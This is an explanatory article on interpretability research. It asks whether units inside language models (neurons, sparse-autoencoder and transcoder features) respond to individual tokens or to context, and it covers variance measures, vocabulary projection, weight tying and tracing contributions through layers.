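# Do the units of a language model represent words or context?

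## Tokens, context and the units to be explained

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the network computes these probabilities from the text. In much of this work, they pick out single quantities inside the network, called units here, record which texts make each one large, and give it a short description such as "legal language" or "expressions of doubt".

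Such descriptions can overstate what a unit represents. A unit labelled "expressions of doubt" may respond to the word "maybe" wherever it occurs, in which case a list of words would describe it better than a concept. Descriptions can also understate what a unit represents, when a unit that looks like a detector for one word responds to that word only in certain contexts. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example. Researchers who study reasoning want to find units that mark backtracking, the point at which a model abandons one approach and tries another. A unit that tracks the word "wait" would miss backtracking in a sentence about finding a route blocked and deciding to try another, and would respond to a request to wait by the entrance, which expresses no backtracking.

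Part of the answer lies in the layout of the network, which limits what any given unit can depend on.

### How text moves through the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes this process for Pythia-70m, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The model splits "The man I saw yesterday" into five tokens, and "The" is number 510 in its vocabulary. Frequent words get their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces that need not match any prefix or suffix a linguist would recognise.

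A token includes the space before a word. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) notes that a common word like "on" can therefore have four different tokens, with and without a capital and with and without the space. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". "The current token" is therefore often narrower than "the current word".

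Each token number picks out one row of the embedding matrix, a list of 512 numbers in Pythia-70m. That vector starts the residual stream at its position, the running vector to which every later layer adds. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a standard layer does two things to the vector x at a position:

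x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers contributed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition. The current token's embedding remains in the vector through the last layer unless other terms cancel it, so a unit at any depth can respond to the token directly.

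The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns these products into weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the value vectors of those positions, each multiplied by its weight. In "We were sitting on the river bank", an example from Solinsky and Pakhomov, a high weight between "river" and "bank" adds a large part of the value vector of "river" to the stream at "bank". Later layers can then distinguish the riverside meaning of "bank" from the financial one.

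In a transformer, information from other tokens reaches a position only through attention. Before the first attention layer, the vector at a position therefore depends only on the token there and, in models such as GPT-2 that add a position vector at the start, on the position itself. A unit that takes its input from this vector cannot be a concept detector in any interesting sense, even if its top examples seem to share a concept.

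Where that boundary falls varies with the architecture. Pythia computes a layer's attention and MLP in parallel from the same input, so its first MLP receives only token embeddings. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) therefore treats the first layer as an extension of the embedding. In Llama 3 the first MLP comes after the first attention layer, so context can already have reached it. A unit's depth limits which context it can use, but finding out what it does use takes a test. For the arithmetic prompts in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), no head in Llama 3 8B had moved information between the numbers and the operator before the first MLP, so that MLP could be analysed on single tokens. Llama also applies position only inside attention, so position did not complicate the analysis.

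### Neurons, autoencoder features and transcoder features

An MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron is one of those coordinates. Its activation is σ(w_in · x + b), with w_in its row of input weights, and the layer adds that activation times the neuron's output weights to the residual stream. The coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity gives a reason to hope that single neurons mean something. Without it, one could rotate the coordinates and undo the rotation in the next matrix, and no axis would be special.

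Individual neurons often don't represent a single property of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper suggests superposition as the cause. The model has more properties of text to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over several neurons, and each neuron ends up responding to several properties.

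A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. Researchers collect a model's internal vectors and train a second, wider network to rebuild each one from a few active entries. In the basic form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), a decoder computes x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁.

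The last term pushes most entries of z to zero. Some versions drop this term and keep only the k largest entries. An SAE feature is one entry of z together with its encoder and decoder directions, and it has its own activation at every token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

Features are distinct from neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared a random subset of the features in a million-feature SAE, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Findings about how strongly a model's neurons represent particular words therefore do not automatically apply to its features.

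A transcoder has the same two-layer shape as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖². Each transcoder feature stands in for a piece of the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE feature describes something present in a vector. The usual transcoder covers one layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also describes a cross-layer kind, which learns to predict contributions to the outputs of its own layer's MLP and all later ones.

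Standard SAEs learn from one token position at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that this favors lexical and formatting detail, which helps reconstruct the vector and competes with meaning for the few active entries. They drew 1,000 features at random from a standard SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and tested them blind. A feature passed if at least six of ten strongly activating contexts shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed. The other 82.8% are not all word detectors, because features with no discernible pattern also fail.

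In a smaller count, Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features, of which 6 appeared to fire on a single token with no contextual pattern. They could interpret 38 of the SAE features, of which 16 appeared to do so. The gap is wide, but the sample is small, and they judged each feature by the examples that activated it most, which can mislead.

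### Four kinds of dependence

The phrase "depends on context" is too broad to be useful on its own. A unit's activation may depend on the current token, on a short run of adjacent tokens (an n-gram), on counts of nearby words, or on meaning that comes from how the words combine.

**The current token.** Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that detect the current token in OPT, a family of models whose neurons are either at zero or on. By their strict standard, a neuron is a token detector if one to five tokens make up at least 95% of its activations and it switches on at least 95% of the time that any of them appears. The largest model they analysed, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 such neurons. The tokens that a neuron detects are mostly variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Gurnee and colleagues found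 that only 1 to 5% of GPT-2 neurons recur when the model is trained again from a different random start, and that this type is the most common among them.

The n-gram "social security" means something that neither word means alone. Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia for neurons that fire on such a pair but not when either word appears with a different one, and they found many. On a wider corpus, the same neurons also fired on unrelated n-grams. Summing the activations of three of them separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly, so the model represents the pair distinctly even though no single neuron represents it alone.

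How researchers train the feature extractor also affects whether its features track words or context. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model, GPT-2. One was trained only to reconstruct the model's internal vectors, and it has separate features for "led by", "goes by", "stop by" and "killed by". The other was trained to take the model's later computation into account, and its features in the same region fire on "by" or "from" across a broad range of contexts.

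One feature in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) stays active through whole passages about pets. It is in a way a topic detector, but a simple mechanism is enough to explain it. An attention head gives weight to earlier tokens such as "dog", "canine" and "veterinary" and carries their information forward. A handmade list of pet words accounts for over 90% of the variance in the feature's source contributions where its activation exceeds 2. The feature depends on context, but it does not need to track how the words relate to each other, such as whether the dog or the vet did the biting.

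The next word can depend on how the earlier words combine. After "the men in the park", a model should predict "are". The phrase has one plural noun and one singular noun, and the singular one is nearer the verb, so the model can't choose the right verb by counting nouns or using the last one. It has to link the verb to its subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov found SAE features in Pythia-70m that do this. When they removed the plural features from the vectors at plural subject nouns, the model produced singular verbs. The model uses one particular feature they found only when other words separate the subject from the verb.

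Shuffling the words of a sentence keeps the words but destroys their arrangement, so it can help show whether a unit responds to which words are present or to how they are combined. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, applied this test to units that are active mainly for one language. They selected the units once on normal text and once on shuffled text, then measured the overlap between the two sets. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai or Japanese, the overlap often exceeded 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those units evidently depend far more on which words or characters are present than on syntax. However, the measure is coarse, because a unit can stay in the selected set even if its activations at particular tokens change considerably.

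Some real units mix these kinds. Gurnee and colleagues describe a Pythia neuron that fires on the token "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages, so it depends on both the current token and its surroundings. Others fit none of the four kinds. Some OPT neurons activate at certain positions in the input regardless of the text, and some GPT-2 neurons respond to the previous token regardless of the current one, for instance when the previous token contains a comma. The comma neuron is almost purely lexical, but a test based only on the current token would miss it.

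### What switches a unit on, and what it does

A unit also has an output side. Bricken and colleagues say that people should be able to interpret both when a good feature is active and what its downstream effects are, and that the two interpretations should be consistent. The two sides depend on different weights. The encoder direction determines when a feature becomes active, and the decoder direction is what it then adds to the residual stream. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) therefore treat a feature as the pair, and point out that either side may be interpretable without the other.

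The token detectors in OPT show how different the words a neuron responds to can be from the words it promotes. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model fires on "weather". Its output raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. This is also how the embedding of the current token can vanish from the sum. Someone who had only the neuron's vocabulary projection, the scores from multiplying its output weights by the unembedding, would never guess the trigger from the top words.

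The reverse is common late in the network. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that raises the scores of the whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, that is, years. They also found suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a related group of tokens and fire more often when the next token actually belongs to that group. A year may plausibly come next in many kinds of text, and the current token is a poor guide to when. Such a unit therefore responds to context, but it changes the scores of particular tokens. Saying without qualification that it "represents a word" leaves unclear whether one means its trigger or its effect. The measure that follows concerns only the trigger.

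### The token share of variance

Take a corpus, pick a position at random, and let t be the token there and f the unit's activation. The law of total variance splits the spread of f in two:

Var(f) = Var(E[f|t]) + E[Var(f|t)]

E[f|t] is the unit's average activation on a given token, so Var(E[f|t]) measures how much that average moves from one token to the next. E[Var(f|t)] is the spread that remains among different occurrences of the same token. The token share of variance is the between-token part divided by the whole:

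token share = Var(E[f|t]) / Var(f)

The average minimizes squared error, so no table that predicts the activation from the token alone can explain more than this share of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues used the two-group version of this quantity in their automated tests on GPT-2 neurons. They divided all positions by a yes-or-no label, such as whether the token contains a digit, and computed how much variance the division removed.

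Suppose we consider only two tokens in a corpus, "bank" and "shore". They are equally common, and each occurs half the time in text about rivers. Three units behave as follows.

| Unit | Fires at 4 on | Average on "bank" | Average on "shore" | Variance | Between-token variance | Token share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | every "bank" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | "bank" in river text | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
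| C | either word in river text | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B is on a quarter of the time, so its mean is 1, its mean square is 16/4 = 4, and its variance is 4 − 1 = 3. Its two token averages, 2 and 0, each differ from the mean by 1, so the between-token variance is 1. The remaining variance of 2 comes from the difference between river banks and financial banks.

"Bank" is the active token in all of unit B's strongest examples, so a reader would very likely describe the unit as "the word bank", which is the correct description of unit A. Unit B differs from A because it is inactive on "bank" in financial text, but a list of top examples leaves out inactive cases. The surrounding sentences all concern rivers, but a reader has to notice this and then check it against the missing cases.

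Another weakness of top examples is that they change with the corpus. Gurnee and colleagues report that one Pythia-70m neuron fires on "prime factors", among many other n-grams, in a sample of 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

The token share also depends on the corpus. Let p be the fraction of "bank" tokens that occur in river text. Unit B's share is p/(2 − p), which is 0.82 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.1, although the unit itself has not changed. If 10% of "bank" tokens and 90% of "shore" tokens occur in river text, Unit C's token averages become 0.4 and 3.6, and its share rises from 0 to 0.64 because the word has become a good clue to the topic.

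If we extend the even split with ordinary text, adding many other tokens on which all three units stay at zero, the shares of B and C both approach 1/2, the fraction of their words' occurrences on which they fire. A unit tied to one word in one setting would then look the same as a unit tied to a setting across two words. A share therefore depends on both the unit and the corpus, and an intermediate value fits more than one account of the unit.

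The decomposition can be extended by letting t stand for the last two tokens instead of one. The share can only stay the same or go up, and the increase measures what the preceding token adds. If river texts always had "river" directly before "bank", and other texts never did, unit B's share would reach 1 at this step, and B would be an n-gram detector. The procedure stops being informative for longer runs, because most runs of six or seven tokens occur only once in a corpus. A table with one entry for each run fits any activation perfectly, so the share rises to 1 whether the unit depends on a tally of words or on what the sentence means. Telling these two cases apart requires changing the text and measuring the unit again.

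## Reading tokens from a unit's weights

Unlike the token share of variance, which changes with the corpus, a unit's weights stay fixed once training ends, and researchers can read tokens from them without running any text through the model. In vocabulary projection, researchers multiply the weights by the embedding or unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then look at the ten or twenty highest-scoring tokens. If these are "title", "titles" and "Title", the unit may stand for that word. Whether that inference is right depends on which weights and which matrix the researchers used, and how deep in the network the unit is.

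### The two projections

A unit reads from the residual stream with one set of weights and writes to it with another. On the reading side, a neuron or feature with input weights w_in gives token t the score

input score(t) = w_in · e_t

where e_t is the token's row of the embedding matrix. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, treat the input weights as a detector, and find out what it detects by presenting it with every token's embedding in turn. Because the residual stream holds the current token's embedding plus whatever earlier layers have added, the sum that decides whether the unit fires has three parts:

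w_in · x + b = w_in · e_t + w_in · (what earlier layers added) + b

The input projection gives the first part only. Information from other tokens can enter only through the second.

A clean list of tokens therefore doesn't show whether the unit also needs context to fire. Suppose two units have the same input weights but different biases, so the token "bank" tops both of their lists with the same score. In each unit, "bank" contributes 4 to the sum, surrounding text about rivers contributes 2, and the unit fires when the total is above zero. The unit with a bias of −3 fires on every "bank", at 1 in financial text and at 3 in river text. The unit with a bias of −5 fires only on "bank" in river text.

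On the writing side, a unit with activation m adds m · w_out to the residual stream. That changes the logit of token t by m times

output score(t) = w_out · u_t

where u_t is the token's column of the unembedding matrix. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call this the static score, because it is the same for every input, and they call m the dynamic coefficient. The softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. If a unit's output score is 1.5 for "tea" and 0.5 for "coffee", an activation of 2 multiplies the odds of "tea" against "coffee" by e², or about 7.4. Some activation functions, including the one in GPT-2, can also produce negative activations, and the unit then pushes down the tokens at the top of its own list.

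The unit's effect depends on the text only through m, which the output projection doesn't use. The projection also measures only the unit's direct effect on the logits. The layers in between take the unit's output as input and may strengthen it or cancel it.

Real models complicate both formulas because each MLP and the unembedding take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size, which depends on everything else in the vector, so projecting one unit alone can't reproduce this step exactly. Dar and colleagues leave it out because, they argue, it changes the length of a contribution and not its direction. This is only roughly true, since GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean and rescales each coordinate by a learned amount. Geva and colleagues tested the effect of the omission in GPT-2 by comparing each neuron's top 30 tokens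 with and without normalisation. Of all the distinct tokens in the two lists, 64.5% appeared in both, which is about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. For random vectors, the overlap was close to zero.

### From the logit lens to single neurons

Researchers first applied projection to whole vectors, with the logit lens in 2020. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in GPT-2 the resulting guesses move fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction from layer to layer. If a vector in the middle of the network can be read as tokens, the vectors that add up to it might be readable too.

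Geva and colleagues tested this on the output weights of single neurons. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer of GPT-2 and of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing read each neuron's top 30 tokens and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. They assigned 37% of the tokens to a pattern in GPT-2 and 55% in the Wikipedia model. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". These words are related in meaning, so a unit that promotes particular tokens can promote a group of related words rather than just one.

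The students also read lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and assigned 16% and 23% of those tokens to patterns. People evidently see patterns in random lists about two-fifths as often as in lists from real neurons, so the impression that a list is coherent is weak evidence on its own. Geva and colleagues think the readers' errors were mostly missed patterns. The readers spent eight and a half minutes on each neuron and could still miss a pattern that depended on rare words or specialist knowledge. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which the team increased the weight of ten neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "peace", which cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

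Dar and colleagues extended the method to the input weights and to attention. In GPT-2 Medium, they compared the top 100 tokens for each neuron's input weights with the top 100 for its output weights. For about 95% of neurons, the two lists overlapped by less than 15%.

They also trained a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and projected the change in its weights. Changes to the weights that read from the residual stream often gave words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes to the weights that write to it did not. This suggests that projecting the input weights can recover something a model has learned to detect, although the evidence comes from one task and one small model.

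A neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large shows how much the two sides can differ. A hackathon team found it while studying how the model chooses between "a" and "an" before producing the next word. They gave the model a prompt about picking fruit in which "apple" called for "an", and a second version with "lemon" instead. Copying this one neuron's activation from the first run into the second restored 50% of the model's preference for "an" over "a". Copying the whole layer's output restored 49%.

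The neuron's output weights have a far higher dot product with "an" than those of any other neuron in the model. On a corpus of about ten million tokens, the model also predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations "an" was always the model's top prediction. The output weights clearly show which word the neuron promotes, but its activation depends on context. It fires most strongly on whatever token comes just before "an", and in the fruit prompt its activation depends on a noun earlier in the text.

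The input projection would mislead here as well. The neuron's input weights also line up with the embedding of "an", so a reader would take the neuron for a detector of that token. The team suggested that the neuron partly serves to strengthen a prediction of "an" that earlier layers have begun to make. The two roles can be confused because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to predict them, so the same direction can mean "the current token is 'an'" or "the next token is 'an'".

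### Counting features with coherent token lists

Liu and Deng applied both projections to the SAE features of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B at every layer. For the input projection, they multiply a feature's encoder weights by the embedding. For the output projection, they multiply its decoder weights, after normalisation, by the unembedding. There were too many token lists to read by hand, so they wrote a rule to decide when a list is coherent. They considered 23 measures and kept three that overlap only moderately.

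The first measure is similarity of spelling. For each pair among the top ten tokens, it counts the single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other, divides by the length of the longer token, and subtracts the result from one. For example, "http" and "https" score 0.8. The second measure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens, which measures how closely related they are inside the model.

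The third measure is entropy. A softmax over the 100 highest scores turns them into weights p_i that sum to one, and the entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i. It is zero if one token has all the weight, and ln 100 (about 4.605) if all 100 tokens have equal weight. A feature passes the test if its spelling and embedding similarities are high enough and its entropy is low enough.

Liu and Deng call the features that pass "semantic", but "token-aligned" is a more accurate name because the rule relies on a spelling measure. "Sofa", "chair" and "bench" are related in meaning, yet every pair of them scores zero, so the rule favours variants of one word over words for one kind of thing. One feature that passes, in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, has "your", "Your" and "yours" at the top of its list, along with translations into other languages.

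Under the output projection, an average of 24.0% of features per layer pass in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. The rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. The input projection gives nearly the same averages in these two models and a similar pattern across layers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, almost no features pass under the output projection in the early layers, but the rate climbs to over 50% in the last. The rate under the input projection starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network. Liu and Deng conclude that early features specialise in recognising input tokens and late ones in predicting output tokens.

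How much weight can the percentages bear? The cut-offs have no natural place to fall, because all three measures vary smoothly across features. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one calibration layer, two-thirds of the way through the network for the output projection and near the start for the input projection. They then applied the same values to every other layer. At the calibration layer, half of the features pass each test by construction. If the three tests were unrelated, one-eighth of features would pass all of them, and if they were perfectly correlated, half would. A joint rate near a quarter is thus partly a product of the choice of the median. Liu and Deng also tried other percentiles, with these average pass rates:

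| Projection | Model | Loose cut-offs (25th percentile) | Median | Strict cut-offs (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Output | Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Output | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Input | Gemma-2-2B | 48.8% | 24.7% | 2.7% |
| Input | Gemma-2-9B | 44.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% |
| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

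The share of Gemma's features that count as token-aligned can be 10% or 50% on the same data, depending on the version of the test. The comparison between layers depends much less on the version. For the output projection, the ranking of layers by pass rate barely changes, with rank correlations of at least 0.95 with the median version. For the input projection, the lowest correlation is 0.72.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because each model has its own cut-offs. The entropy limit for Gemma's output projection is about 0.6, equivalent to an even spread over fewer than two tokens. For Llama it is 2.9, equivalent to an even spread over about 18. On the input side, all the limits are within 0.01 of the maximum, so a feature can pass with its weight spread almost evenly over all 100 tokens. The input-side formula has no normalisation step, and a softmax over small scores is nearly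 flat. The entropy test still ranks features there, but passing it is very weak evidence that a feature singles out a token.

### Checking the lists with a judge and with ablations

To check the rule, Liu and Deng used another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to judge from the tokens alone whether a feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. For each of eight layers per model and projection, it rated 1,000 features that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three. Cohen's kappa between the rule and Llama's ratings averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With equal numbers of passes and failures, this means they agreed on about 92% of features.

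The agreement is high, but the sample left out all the hard cases, which are the features that passed some tests and failed others. The judge also read the same kind of list that the rule had scored, so its verdicts are evidence that the lists are coherent, but they don't show whether the features respond to the listed tokens in text.

For the ablations, Liu and Deng ran the models on text. They drew 100 token-aligned features at eight layers each in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they used the prompt that activates it most, cut off at the token where it peaks. They then set the feature to zero and recorded how far the logit of its top projected token moved. For comparison, they removed a second feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, but had failed all three tests.

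Removing the token-aligned feature had a larger effect than removing the comparison feature in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median shift was 0.8 to 7.1 for token-aligned features and 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features. In Gemma, the effect of removing token-aligned features grew from about 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40, as one would expect when fewer layers remain to alter a feature's output.

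The design favours this outcome in two ways. First, the measured token was always the one that the token-aligned feature's decoder promotes most, and there was no reason to expect the comparison feature to affect it. Second, the features were matched on the length of their decoder vectors but not on activation, and an ablation removes the decoder vector multiplied by the activation. The token-aligned feature was at its peak activation, while the comparison feature only had to be active.

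Liu and Deng also report the KL divergence between the whole next-token distributions before and after the change, which avoids the first problem. The medians were 0.016 to 0.38 for token-aligned features and at most 0.005 for the others. So the output projection predicts what these features do in a real run, and later layers do not cancel the effect. It is less certain how much more these features matter than others, because the second problem remains.

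None of this tests the input projection. Setting a feature to zero removes what it writes but does not show what activated it, as Liu and Deng point out. Their account of early Llama features as token recognisers is based on the weights and the judge's reading of the lists.

### A trigger or an effect

In early layers, the top tokens in a feature's output projection are often the ones that trigger the feature, though we would expect them to be the ones it promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this on 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the top 20 tokens of its output projection. For the input score, they collected the tokens on which the feature peaks across 20 to 100 example sentences and calculated the fraction that are in the top 20. They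 then turned the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and based the output score on how much the leading token from the top 20 gained in rank and probability.

In the first half of the network, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses, and in between, both scores are low. A few features score high on both, but most score high on only one or neither.

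A layer 8 feature has "PRIMARY", "Primary" and "primary" at the top of its token list. Its input score is 0.82, so it mostly fires on that word. When Arad and colleagues turned it up strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", with an occasional "primary", as if continuing from the word "primary". A layer 22 feature has "hair" and its variants at the top of its list, but its input score is zero, so it never peaked on a token from that list in the example sentences. Turning it up moderately produced fluent text about a girl's hair. Because the two lists look alike, a reader who had only the lists would probably describe both features as word detectors.

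Some lists mix tokens that activate a feature with tokens it promotes. One layer 18 feature fires mostly on "contact", which tops its list, but the model writes "lenses", which is further down, when the feature is turned up. *From Input to Output* (2026), which develops an automated system for describing SAE features, reports the same difficulty in shallow layers, where projection can restate what made the feature fire. The system therefore measures a feature's effects by changing the feature and observing which tokens become more likely.

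An input score of zero doesn't prove context dependence either. The "hair" feature might fire on one other word that often precedes "hair", like the "weather" neuron in OPT. It would then be a word detector even though the word it detects isn't on its list.

These results help to explain Gemma's U-shape. Gemma uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and the encoder and decoder vectors of its SAE features point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the 9B model. The two projections therefore multiply similar vectors by the same matrix, so a U-shape is expected under both. The left arm is probably mostly features that recognise tokens and the right arm mostly features that predict them, which matches the pattern in Arad and colleagues' scores for the same models. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and its two arms appear under different projections.

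A token's input and output vectors can point in almost unrelated directions. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model trained once with tied and once with untied embeddings. In the untied version, the average cosine similarity between a token's input vector and its output vector was 0.012. A feature that reads and writes exactly along the input embedding of "bank" would therefore produce noise under the output projection in that version. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other, the similarity reached only 0.574.

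*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares all four pairings of encoder or decoder with embedding or unembedding as a basis for written descriptions. According to Liu and Deng, that work dropped the embedding because it gave worse results. Dropping it in Llama-3.1-8B would hide nearly all of the early features that recognise tokens.

Tied embeddings, which use one matrix for both input and output, are biased toward output. Lopardo and colleagues found that the shared matrix in the tied OLMo resembles the untied model's output matrix (0.719 after linear alignment) more than its input matrix (0.525). Early in training, the shared matrix receives much larger gradients from the output layer than from the input side. When the team scaled up the input gradients, the bias shrank. So in a tied model, even the projection meant to show which tokens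 activate a unit uses a matrix shaped mainly for prediction.

The problem a researcher faces depends on whether the model ties its input and output embeddings. GPT-2 and Gemma do, while Pythia and Llama 3 keep them separate. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion up, so findings can differ in kind between two sizes of the same family.

### When the list makes no sense

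At around layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 1% of features pass Liu and Deng's test under either projection. An incoherent list probably doesn't mean that a feature depends on context. If it did, nearly every feature at that depth would be contextual, which would be surprising because many SAE features from well inside Pythia-410M appeared to fire on a single token in the small blind count.

A better explanation is that the middle of the network no longer stores tokens in the embedding's coordinates. A model could rotate all of its vectors after some layer and undo the rotation before the end without changing its predictions. Every projection in between would give nonsense, even though the vectors would still contain all the information about the current token. Residual connections discourage such a complete change because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, but gradual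 change does occur. Belrose and colleagues compared how the coordinates of the residual stream vary together at different layers of Pythia-12B, and found that these patterns differ more between layers that are farther apart. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names the assumption of shared coordinates as the main limitation of vocabulary projection.

The logit lens has the same problem. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token. The same calculation can therefore return a prediction, the input or nothing readable, depending on the model.

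Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. It replaces the vector h with Ah + b before applying the unembedding, with A and b trained to bring the result close to the model's final next-token prediction. The corrected predictions are far more accurate than those of the logit lens. The correction helps show what a vector will lead the model to produce, but it wasn't trained to recover the current input token.

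A unit in the middle of the network may therefore respond to every "bank" and nothing else, even though its input projection looks random. It may be responding to the vector that earlier MLPs have produced from "bank", which can have little in common with the original embedding. To find the trigger from the weights, one has to follow the token through the layers before the unit and project onto the resulting vector.

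## Tracing weights through earlier layers and attention

Following a token through the earlier layers is difficult because every MLP is nonlinear. The effect of changing one part of an MLP's input depends on the rest of that input, so a result from one text may not hold for another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds, on one input, that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some feature after an MLP. That test doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. They therefore replace the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse imitation of it, and analyse the transcoder's weights.

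### Splitting a contribution in two

Each active transcoder feature adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream, and later features read the stream through their encoder vectors. The contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same position is therefore

contribution = z_i × (dec_i · enc_j)

The activation z_i depends on the text, but the product of the two vectors is fixed after training. If the product is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 6, feature i adds 3 to the sum that determines whether feature j fires. If feature i is inactive, it adds nothing, however large the product. No such fixed number exists for two SAE features on either side of an MLP.

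Contributions from other positions come through attention heads. Through one head, the token at position s adds

(attention weight from t to s) × (enc_j · W_OV x_s)

to feature j at position t. Here x_s is the vector at position s, and W_OV is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights as given for each text. Their calculation shows what a head brought from each token, but not why the head attended to that token. If a unit depends on context because a head attends to different places in different texts, half of the explanation is missing.

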